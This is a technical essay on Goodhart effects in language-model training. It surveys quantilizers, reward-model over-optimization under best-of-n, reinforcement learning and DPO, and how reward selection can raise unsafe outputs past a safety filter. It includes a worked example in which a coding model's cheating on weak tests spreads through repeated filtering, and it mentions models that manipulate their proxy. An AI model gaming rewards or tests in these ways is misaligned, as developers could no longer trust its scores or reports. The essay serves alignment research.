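If the error in a score is independent of the target value, keeping only outputs that score above a threshold cannot lower the average target value. A good output needs less favorable error than a bad one to pass, so it is at least as likely to be kept. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up where you started is not so terrible. The essay's defenders replied that the term was modelled on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while it learns another. They added that it would be bad for a developer if an alignment method left a model no better aligned than before.

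But independence is a strong assumption, and the example that opened this section violates it, because only bad outputs got the inflated scores. Another commenter gave a more realistic case, in which smiling faces normally indicate happy people but would stop doing so in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. An expert's opinion of a proposal is also normally informative, unless the proposal is skilled manipulation. Each proxy fails in a particular kind of situation, which an optimizer may seek out.

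When a proxy's errors depend on the target, there is no limit to the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the target, but has heavier tails where the target is worse. As selection for a high proxy score tightens, the expected target value goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked the error's mean and variance at each level of the target would find nothing wrong with this proxy.

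Making a proxy more accurate can even hurt. Kwa and colleagues start with a normally distributed target and normal noise twice as large, and in this case tighter selection always helps. They then remove the noise from every output more than one standard deviation from average. The very highest scores now go almost entirely to outputs near the average that got large positive noise, and the average target value can no longer exceed one standard deviation above average.

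To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and none of the tests clearly showed heavy tails. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but Llama would almost never write that sequence.

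Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. If the errors were also independent of quality, selecting more strictly for high scores should always have improved quality, yet OpenAI had measured falling quality under strong optimization of its own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of quality, since the features that earn an undeserved high reward may also be features that people dislike. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

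### Three experiments with quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizing with imitation and maximization on three modified control tasks and games. Each task had recorded human demonstrations and a proxy that differed from the target in a known way.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | Target | What the maximizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
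| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | To stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | To trap the ball there |

The maximizers were reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy. Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained the quantilizers to imitate the top fraction q, which ranged from one half to one hundredth. The baseline imitated all the demonstrations. Carey ran each imitator and quantilizer with five random seeds.

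In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy score but did badly on the target, where the quantilizers did better. This supports the view that a flawed score is less dangerous when used to choose examples than when maximized. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so selecting by the proxy was safe there but brought no benefit.

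Contrary to theoretical predictions, quantilizing worked best in Hopper, even though Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas a real network only approximates this from a limited number of demonstrations. The amount of data may have mattered a lot, since one hundredth of the demonstrations is 38 recordings in Hopper but only about four games in Video Pinball.

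### When the proxy underestimates good outputs

Taylor's bound counts only hidden costs. Many proxies also give low scores to good outputs, as toxicity classifiers do with harmless tweets in African American English. These hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the starting average, so a developer who looks only at the average error can miss the costs. Suppose 90% of outputs are one point better than their scores suggest and 10% are nine points worse, so that the errors average zero. If those 10% have the highest scores, keeping only the top 10% loses nine points per output.

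Carey extended the guarantee to this case. Let k be the average net hidden loss in the demonstrations, and let c be the most by which the proxy can underestimate an output. Then

E_Q[target] ≥ E_Q[proxy] − k/q − (1/q − 1) · c.

The last term accounts for the loss of hidden benefits. At q = 0.1 it equals nine times c, which is the loss in the example. As long as c is finite, quantilizing still offers the best guarantee of any strategy, although the best q may be 1, which is imitation.

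The advantage disappears if the proxy can underestimate outputs without limit. If its overestimates are still limited, either plain imitation or maximization gives the best guarantee, depending on the size of the hidden losses. Maximization can be reasonable here because the developer knows the largest possible loss. If errors are unlimited in both directions, every strategy except imitation could do arbitrarily badly.

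### How small the starting cost has to be

Even when the bound applies, it can allow a catastrophe, because a small expected harm divided by a small q can be large. Suppose one output in a million from the starting distribution would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise the risk to one in 1,000 per output. At that rate, at least one disaster is more likely than not over 1,000 independent outputs. If disasters are more common than q in the starting distribution, the bound allows every output to be a disaster. For a model trained on a corpus in which 2% of the text is harmful, the bound gives no protection against harmful text when q is below 0.02.

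Developers would also have to know the average harm before selection, and they can rarely measure it for the worst outcomes. To be 95% confident that a type of output occurs less than once in a million, they would have to check about three million outputs and find none of that type. Some tasks can also force them to use a very small q, which makes the guarantee almost useless. If only one in a billion human-like attempts at a task would succeed, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed reliably.

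GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page for writing on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In one of the posts it lists, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considers what would make the method useful. A modest factor of improvement over the human demonstrators has to be enough. Everything important has to appear in either the proxy or the demonstrators' behavior, and selection must not make rare but enormous hidden benefits less common. The proxy score also has to rise steeply enough among the better demonstrations to justify departing from imitation.

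Carey left open whether any important real task meets these conditions, and thought that a fully general autonomous system would not, because its actions could have unlimited hidden effects in both directions. A more modest use is a mild data filter that discards the worst-scoring half of a corpus, which can at most double the share of any kind of text. Keeping only the top thousandth could make some kinds a thousand times as common.

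## Do best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning over-optimize a reward model differently?

A developer can't tell from theory whether a particular proxy's errors are harmless or dangerous. Measuring this is expensive because someone has to judge the true quality of the outputs at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score is the *gold score*, a stronger measure that stands in for the target in an experiment. They then optimized against smaller reward models, the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed. *Over-optimization* begins when further increases in the proxy score come with decreases in the gold score.

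### A reward model in place of human judges

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for checking and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

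They usually optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already been fine-tuned on human-written answers. To raise the proxy score, they used best-of-n in one set of experiments and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in the other. They set the starting model's average score to zero.

One riddle from the best-of-n experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives an idea of what the 12-million-parameter proxy preferred.

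| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are noisy, and a clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts. In the last row, the right answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so the gold model is itself a flawed proxy for human judgement. The experiments measure what goes wrong when a small model imitates the gold model imperfectly, but not the gold model's own errors.

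### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For both methods the gold score rose and then fell, but different formulas fitted best:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial to describe the data. The second formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

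Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is where ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values back into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
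| Value of d at which all the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at that point, compared with KL at the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Best-of-n rarely goes far past the point where true reward peaks, because its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, true reward peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples.

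Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they already had.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference. When the model being optimized had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

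### How selection can over-optimize without changing the mix

Best-of-n keeps the starting model's mix of good and bad outputs at each proxy score, yet it over-optimized. The starting model's outputs with the highest proxy scores must therefore be worse, on average, than some of its outputs with lower scores.

For a given prompt, let g(s) be the average gold score of the starting model's answers that have proxy score s. Best-of-n can't change g. A larger n only moves the winning answers towards higher values of s, so if g never fell as s rose, the winners' average gold score could never fall either. It did fall, so for at least some prompts, the starting model's answers with the very highest proxy scores must be worse on average than some with slightly lower scores. The tornado answer is an example, and drawing 100 samples from the starting model was enough to find it.

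This also rules out the mildest explanation, independent and normally distributed noise, because more selection would then always help. Gao and colleagues attribute only the gold score's initial shortfall against the proxy score, which α reflects, to this regressional effect. They attribute most of the later decline, the β term, to extremal failures, in which answers are unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

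A falling gold score does not prove adversarial pressure, because the reward model's errors may have been there from the beginning. A developer who uses only best-of-n selection can look for these errors in a sample of the starting model's answers, but the sample would need tens of thousands of answers per prompt to cover the range that best-of-60,000 reaches.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

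Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. This is because best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each reinforcement-learning step starts where the previous one ended. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Reinforcement learning can reach a higher KL divergence before the gold score falls, but this does not show that it is safer. As Gao and colleagues point out, KL divergence ignores the direction of a change. If a model starts using different synonyms, the divergence rises while both scores stay the same, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at a low KL. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods. OpenAI's question-answering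 system WebGPT did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, but perhaps only because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites, so that result does not settle which method is better either.

Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods optimize. The two methods looked much more alike on this plot. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked somewhat higher than that of best-of-n.

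This result is the most relevant to adversarial pressure, and it is a little surprising. If training on the proxy had made the answers at each proxy score much worse, the reinforcement-learning curve should have stayed well below the best-of-n curve, but it was below only at the start. So most of the harm in these experiments seems to have come from errors that also affected plain selection. The evidence is indirect because the curves compare averages. Two sets of answers can have the same average proxy score but very different spreads, and that difference could hide a change in the quality of answers at each proxy score or be mistaken for one. A direct test would compare the gold scores of individual answers with the same proxy score, before and after training.

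Adding a KL penalty to the reward let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score at that KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

They also did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models, which had at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak to do this. They expected that later models might be able to, and that the curves might then stop holding, perhaps abruptly. The similarity between the two methods in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about much more capable models.

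### The same law for best-of-n and an idealized optimizer

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to study how much optimization a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

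Their answer starts from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then no method can raise the average gold score by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

When K is the smaller term, the limit is proportional to √K, which is d. This explains why the gold score in the 2022 experiments at first rose roughly in proportion to d. Best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, can gain at most 3.4 standard deviations, and would gain 3.2 with a perfect proxy. When the data term is smaller, further optimization by any method can't help, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain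 by about a tenth.

A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, and it held for both best-of-n and *exponential tilting*, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score. This agreement is a limited test of whether best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ, because both methods they compared reweight outputs by score alone and so preserve the mix of outputs at each score. Tilting is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would achieve if training were perfect. If real reinforcement learning behaves worse than best-of-n, the cause has to be something that tilting leaves out, namely how gradient updates to shared weights change many outputs at once.

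### Over-optimization without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In its original form, it uses a fixed set of pairs, and nothing scores the model's own outputs during training. One might hope that this prevents over-optimization.

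Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Models allowed to move far from the starting model did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

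The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence of which kind of optimization produced it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example with three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of these two answers, so a model that gives each of them a probability of one half has the same loss as a model that gives almost all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences missing from the data.

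Ordinary imitation does not have this problem. A model trained by next-token prediction on the first two answers would incur a high loss if it made both improbable. Training on a fixed dataset is not enough to protect a model, since DPO does that too. Imitation is protected because its loss falls as the examples themselves become more probable, whereas DPO's loss falls as a difference between examples grows.

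### Newer tests of best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on a larger scale, using 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. An established reward model served as the gold standard. The proxies had only 44 million parameters, and some were trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were noisy. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew, as it had in 2022. Choosing n at the peak avoided the loss, and so did a softer form of selection that sometimes returns an answer other than the top-scoring one. Both methods need some gold scores to find the right setting.

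Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward from best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. This claim is too strong. Suppose answers are good if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 returns a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-50 only 5%, and best-of-1,000 63%, so the average reverses direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality reverses direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but a developer would have to check that. A developer who has tested values of n up to 50 can't safely assume that the trend continues.

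Real systems often use two scores, one to filter out unsafe answers and another to choose the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this combination in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 714 prompts, most of them harmful requests. They discarded the answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe, and selected the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the selected answer was safe.

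With a single answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. Choosing at random among the passing answers kept the rate close to that level. Choosing the best of 256 with the Beaver reward model raised the rate to 13.4%, while choosing from the same answers with the Skywork reward model lowered it to 6.8%. Prompts for which no safe answer passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points of both rates, so nearly all the difference came from how the two reward models ranked safe answers against unsafe ones.

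Selecting by a score preserves the mix of answers only at each value of that score. In this case selection used the second score, and with Beaver it made unsafe answers more common among those the safety filter had approved. By the definition used here, that looks like adversarial pressure on the filter, although there was no training and nobody was trying to evade it. (Strictly, the definition applies at each exact filter score, whereas Wachi and colleagues measured all answers above a threshold.) The size of the effect can't be predicted from the filter's average accuracy. In their theoretical analysis, even a very small share of missed unsafe answers comes to dominate the selected answers as n grows, if those unsafe answers are the most likely to get extreme rewards.

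### Newer tests of reinforcement learning

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert judge. It wrote an assessment of each story and then scored it out of 100. Training directly on these scores raised them by 39 points, and the other results are compared with this gain.

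The researchers then replaced the expert with cheaper proxies. One proxy learned to predict only the expert's score. Reinforcement learning over-optimized it within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers retrained it between rounds on new stories and new expert scores. Another proxy, which learned from the same number of examples to reproduce the expert's entire written assessment, was much more robust. With this proxy updated every 800 steps, the model made the full 39-point gain. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between the two proxies was large compared with the variation between runs.

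The repeated failures qualify a 2022 prediction by Gao and colleagues, who calculated under simplifying assumptions that training fresh reward models during a run should raise the gold score. Suppose a developer divides a run of total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The k rounds add up to d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which is β·d·ln k more than a single round would contribute over the same distance. Ye and Benton's number-only proxy shows that new labels can briefly restore a proxy's accuracy without making it any harder to exploit.

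Ye and Benton also tracked how well the proxy's scores correlated with the expert's during training. For the number-only proxy, the correlation jumped after each update and collapsed within a few hundred steps. This pattern would be expected if the model were learning to produce stories that the proxy overrates, but selection alone can also weaken the correlation among high-scoring outputs.

A proxy's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes story-writing models trained with an online version of DPO, in which a judge repeatedly compares two fresh outputs of the current model. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings, on a scale like the one used for chess players. One of the smaller judges, which reasoned in writing before each verdict, agreed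 with the gold judge on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs. The model trained with it reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a model trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of pairs, had a rating of 542.

In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave their verdict without reasoning produced the higher peak, although they were less accurate on the fixed pairs. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

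The effect of a reward model's accuracy is more predictable in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while a reinforcement-learning update also depends on how far apart they are. Training may therefore be very slow with a reward model that ranks perfectly but gives nearly equal scores to most outputs.

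## Where does conditioning end and maximization begin?

In theory, reinforcement learning and conditioning can produce the same model. With a KL penalty and perfect training, reinforcement learning amounts to exponential tilting, which preserves the mix of good and bad outputs at each score, just as a filter does. Any adversarial pressure from a penalized reward must therefore come from real training's failure to reach the optimum.

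### The optimum of a penalized reward

Let P be the starting model, Q the new model and r(x) the reward for an output x. The developer maximizes

J(Q) = E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q‖P),

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. (It is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) The best possible Q is

Q*(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where exp(y) means e to the power y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β · [ln Q*(x) − ln P(x) + ln Z]. Putting this into J makes the ln P terms cancel:

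J(Q) = β ln Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*).

The first term is the same for every Q, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when Q equals Q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof.

Suppose a model produces three kinds of output, with scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The penalty determines the share of each kind at the optimum.

| Penalty β | Score 0.90 | Score 0.95 | Score 0.99 | KL from start, in nats |
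|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 62% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.9 |

As β goes to zero, the optimum becomes a pure maximizer, which produces only the highest-scoring outputs. If the outputs scoring 0.99 are veiled insults, a weak penalty makes every output a veiled insult, even though the mix of outputs at 0.99 has not changed. The formula also requires Z to be finite, and it may not be if scores are heavy-tailed.

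### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In one of the paper's examples, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor equals that probability. Drawing texts from the starting model and keeping each one with that probability would give the same distribution as the optimum.

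With a smaller β, the factor is the probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.01, a text gets the weight it would deserve if 100 independent classifiers had each assigned it that probability. Because there is only one classifier, a penalty this weak counts the same evidence, including any mistakes, 100 times. Most reward scores are not calibrated log-probabilities, so developers usually can't tell which β would count the evidence once.

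Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single best output, even if the reward is perfect. They note that reinforcement learning without a penalty often produces repetitive text, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They attribute the success of the standard method to the penalty rather than to reward maximization.

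Their reading also separates two kinds of failure. A developer can choose a bad target distribution, or choose a good one and approximate it badly. A flawed proxy causes the first kind, which a perfect optimizer would not fix.

Korbak and colleagues noted that their view did not yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The optimum has this property if the starting model's scores are normally distributed, because it then exactly reaches the square-root limit that Aouad and colleagues derived.

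### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β approaches zero, the penalized optimum becomes the starting model restricted to its passing outputs, which is the distribution a perfect filter would produce. In this limit, maximization gives the same result as conditioning. But when β is exactly zero, every distribution over passing outputs earns the full reward, including one that always produces the same output.

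The training updates are closely related too. Let q be the model's chance of passing on some prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction that raises q fastest, the gradient ∇q. Since q is the total probability of the passing outputs,

∇q = Σ_pass ∇Q(x) = Σ_pass Q(x) · ∇ln Q(x) = q · E[∇ln Q(x) | x passes].

*Filtered fine-tuning* draws outputs from the model, keeps those that pass, and raises their average log-probability. If q is the probability that an output passes, the expected gradient of log-probability over passing outputs is ∇q/q = ∇ln q. *RL2ML* (2026) also notes that averaging over successful samples estimates this gradient. For any one prompt, a step of filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples therefore differs from the policy gradient only in length, not direction.

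The lengths matter when there are many prompts. If every prompt contributes equally, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the factor 1/q gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare. A prompt with a 1% pass rate has its gradient multiplied by 100, compared with 2 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate. But if developers pool all the passing samples, easy prompts contribute more of them, and the factor cancels. Pooling therefore gives the ordinary policy gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship with a series,

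ln q = −(1 − q) − (1 − q)²/2 − (1 − q)³/3 − …,

of which ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term.

### Where the two methods part

The equivalence holds only while the samples come from the current model. If developers keep training on the same passing samples, the model learns to copy a fixed distribution. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that this limits how much the model can improve before developers have to sample from it again.

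A model might give answer A to a prompt 6% of the time, B 2% of the time, and C 92% of the time. A and B pass the filter, and C fails, so the filtered data is 75% A and 25% B. A model that fits this data perfectly will produce that mixture and then stop changing.

An unpenalized reward has no such target. In the simplest model, with one adjustable number per answer, each policy-gradient step raises the numbers for A and B in proportion to their current probabilities. A starts more common, so its number grows faster. If training follows the gradient exactly, A's share of the passing outputs rises from 75% to 98.5% by the time 99% of all outputs pass.

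If A is a veiled insult and B is a kind remark, the reward has put adversarial pressure on the classifier, because an output that passes it is now more likely to be an insult. If A is the kind remark and B is the insult, the same process nearly eliminates the insults.

Filtered fine-tuning would do the same if developers took one small step on each fresh batch and discarded the batch afterward, since the gradients point in the same direction. Training to convergence on a fixed set of examples is what preserves the 3:1 ratio.

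### Three cases of repeated filtering

Suppose a developer filters a model's outputs, trains the model to copy the survivors, and repeats. The result depends on the filter.

If the filter is fixed and deterministic and the new model perfectly copies the outputs that passed, everything it produces will pass too, so further rounds of filtering remove nothing. Taylor's bound for a single selection therefore holds for any number of rounds.

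If the developer instead keeps the top half of the outputs each time, the threshold rises as the model's scores improve. After ten rounds, only the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution remains, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original. Outputs with the same score keep their original proportions relative to one another, but a rare kind of high-scoring output can become 1,024 times as common. Continuing indefinitely would produce a pure maximizer, even though each round only trains the model to imitate the outputs that were kept.

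In the third case, the developer filters attempts whose success varies. Suppose a coding model cheats on 0.1% of its attempts, for example by exploiting weak tests. Cheating always passes, while honest work passes 60% of the time. The developer keeps the passing attempts, trains the model to copy their mix of strategies, and then has it attempt new problems. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

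| Rounds of filtering | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 65.7% |
| 14 | 56% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 96% | 98.6% |

A single round of imitation is almost harmless, and the pass rate gives little warning for several more rounds. By the fourteenth round, a passing attempt is more likely than not to be a cheat. The developer has never trained on a reward, so imitation alone has created this adversarial pressure.

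After k rounds of filtering, a strategy with pass rate p has had its starting probability multiplied by p^k, apart from rescaling. Maximizing the reward ln p with a penalty weight β of 1/k gives the same distribution. Fourteen rounds, for example, correspond to β = 1/14, and each further round weakens the penalty.

The calculation assumes that the honest pass rate stays at 60%. If it instead rose to 70%, 80%, 90% and then 100% over successive rounds, cheating would level off at 0.33%. So the danger depends on whether the model learns to solve the problems before the cheating spreads.

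One real example looks more like the first case. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), Costello, Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on its own correct solutions to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% in the next three. Their filter compared answers with known solutions, which leaves less room for cheating than a learned classifier would.

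### GRPO compared with filtered fine-tuning

Recent experiments have compared filtered fine-tuning with *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers pass or all fail, the group has no effect on the weights.

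*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that with a pass/fail reward, GRPO reduces to a form of repeated filtered fine-tuning. But this form also lowers the probability of failing answers, which imitation never does. When the samples come from the current model, this doesn't change the expected direction of an update on a single prompt, because the average of ∇ln Q over all outputs is zero, which makes lowering the probability of failures equivalent to raising the probability of passes. With old samples the difference can be large. Le Roux and colleagues show that an update can keep lowering the probability of old failing answers without limit and eventually damage the model.

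*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on only the passing answers, with new answers drawn from the current model at every iteration. The training set had about 860,000 maths problems. With a correction for slightly outdated samples and a limit on large updates, this filtered fine-tuning came within 0.2 points of GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers lost variety sooner, and GRPO overtook it later in training.

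Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a larger gap on a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training problems. GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8.4 points when the training problems were easy, by 9.2 when their difficulty was mixed, and by 10.9 on a subset that the starting model solved only sometimes. The filtered models learned from answers sampled once from the starting model. Three rounds of filtering, each with new samples, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the sometimes-solved subset.

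| Experiment | Filtered samples come from | Filtered fine-tuning, passing answers only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B model, maths | Current model | 52.3% (56.1% with corrections) | 56.3% |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B model, school maths | Current model | 75.0% | 78.2% |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B model, number puzzles | Current model | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| Samineni and colleagues, 0.5B model, number puzzles | Current model | 44.0% | 37.7% |
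| Chaudhry, 4B model, mixed counting problems | Starting model | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Chaudhry, 4B model, problems sometimes solved | Starting model | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Chaudhry, same problems, three rounds | Model from the previous round | 70.1% | 77.8% |

Chaudhry says that these results do not contradict the two earlier studies, because those studies' filtered methods resampled at every iteration. But fresh samples cannot be the whole explanation. On Samineni and colleagues' number puzzles, passing-only training also used fresh samples, yet with the larger model it was 18 points behind GRPO. Adding failing answers recovered 12 of those points. With the smaller model, passing-only training was ahead of GRPO.

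Chaudhry's comparison does not separate several possible causes of the difference between GRPO and filtered fine-tuning. GRPO learned from failures, refreshed its samples 300 times and used a larger learning rate than filtered fine-tuning. The training data may also have limited filtered fine-tuning, since only 595 of the 7,961 passing answers to the mixed problems were for hard problems. Chaudhry tuned the settings for filtered fine-tuning but not for GRPO, yet no single-round run of filtered fine-tuning clearly improved on the starting model's 67.3%.

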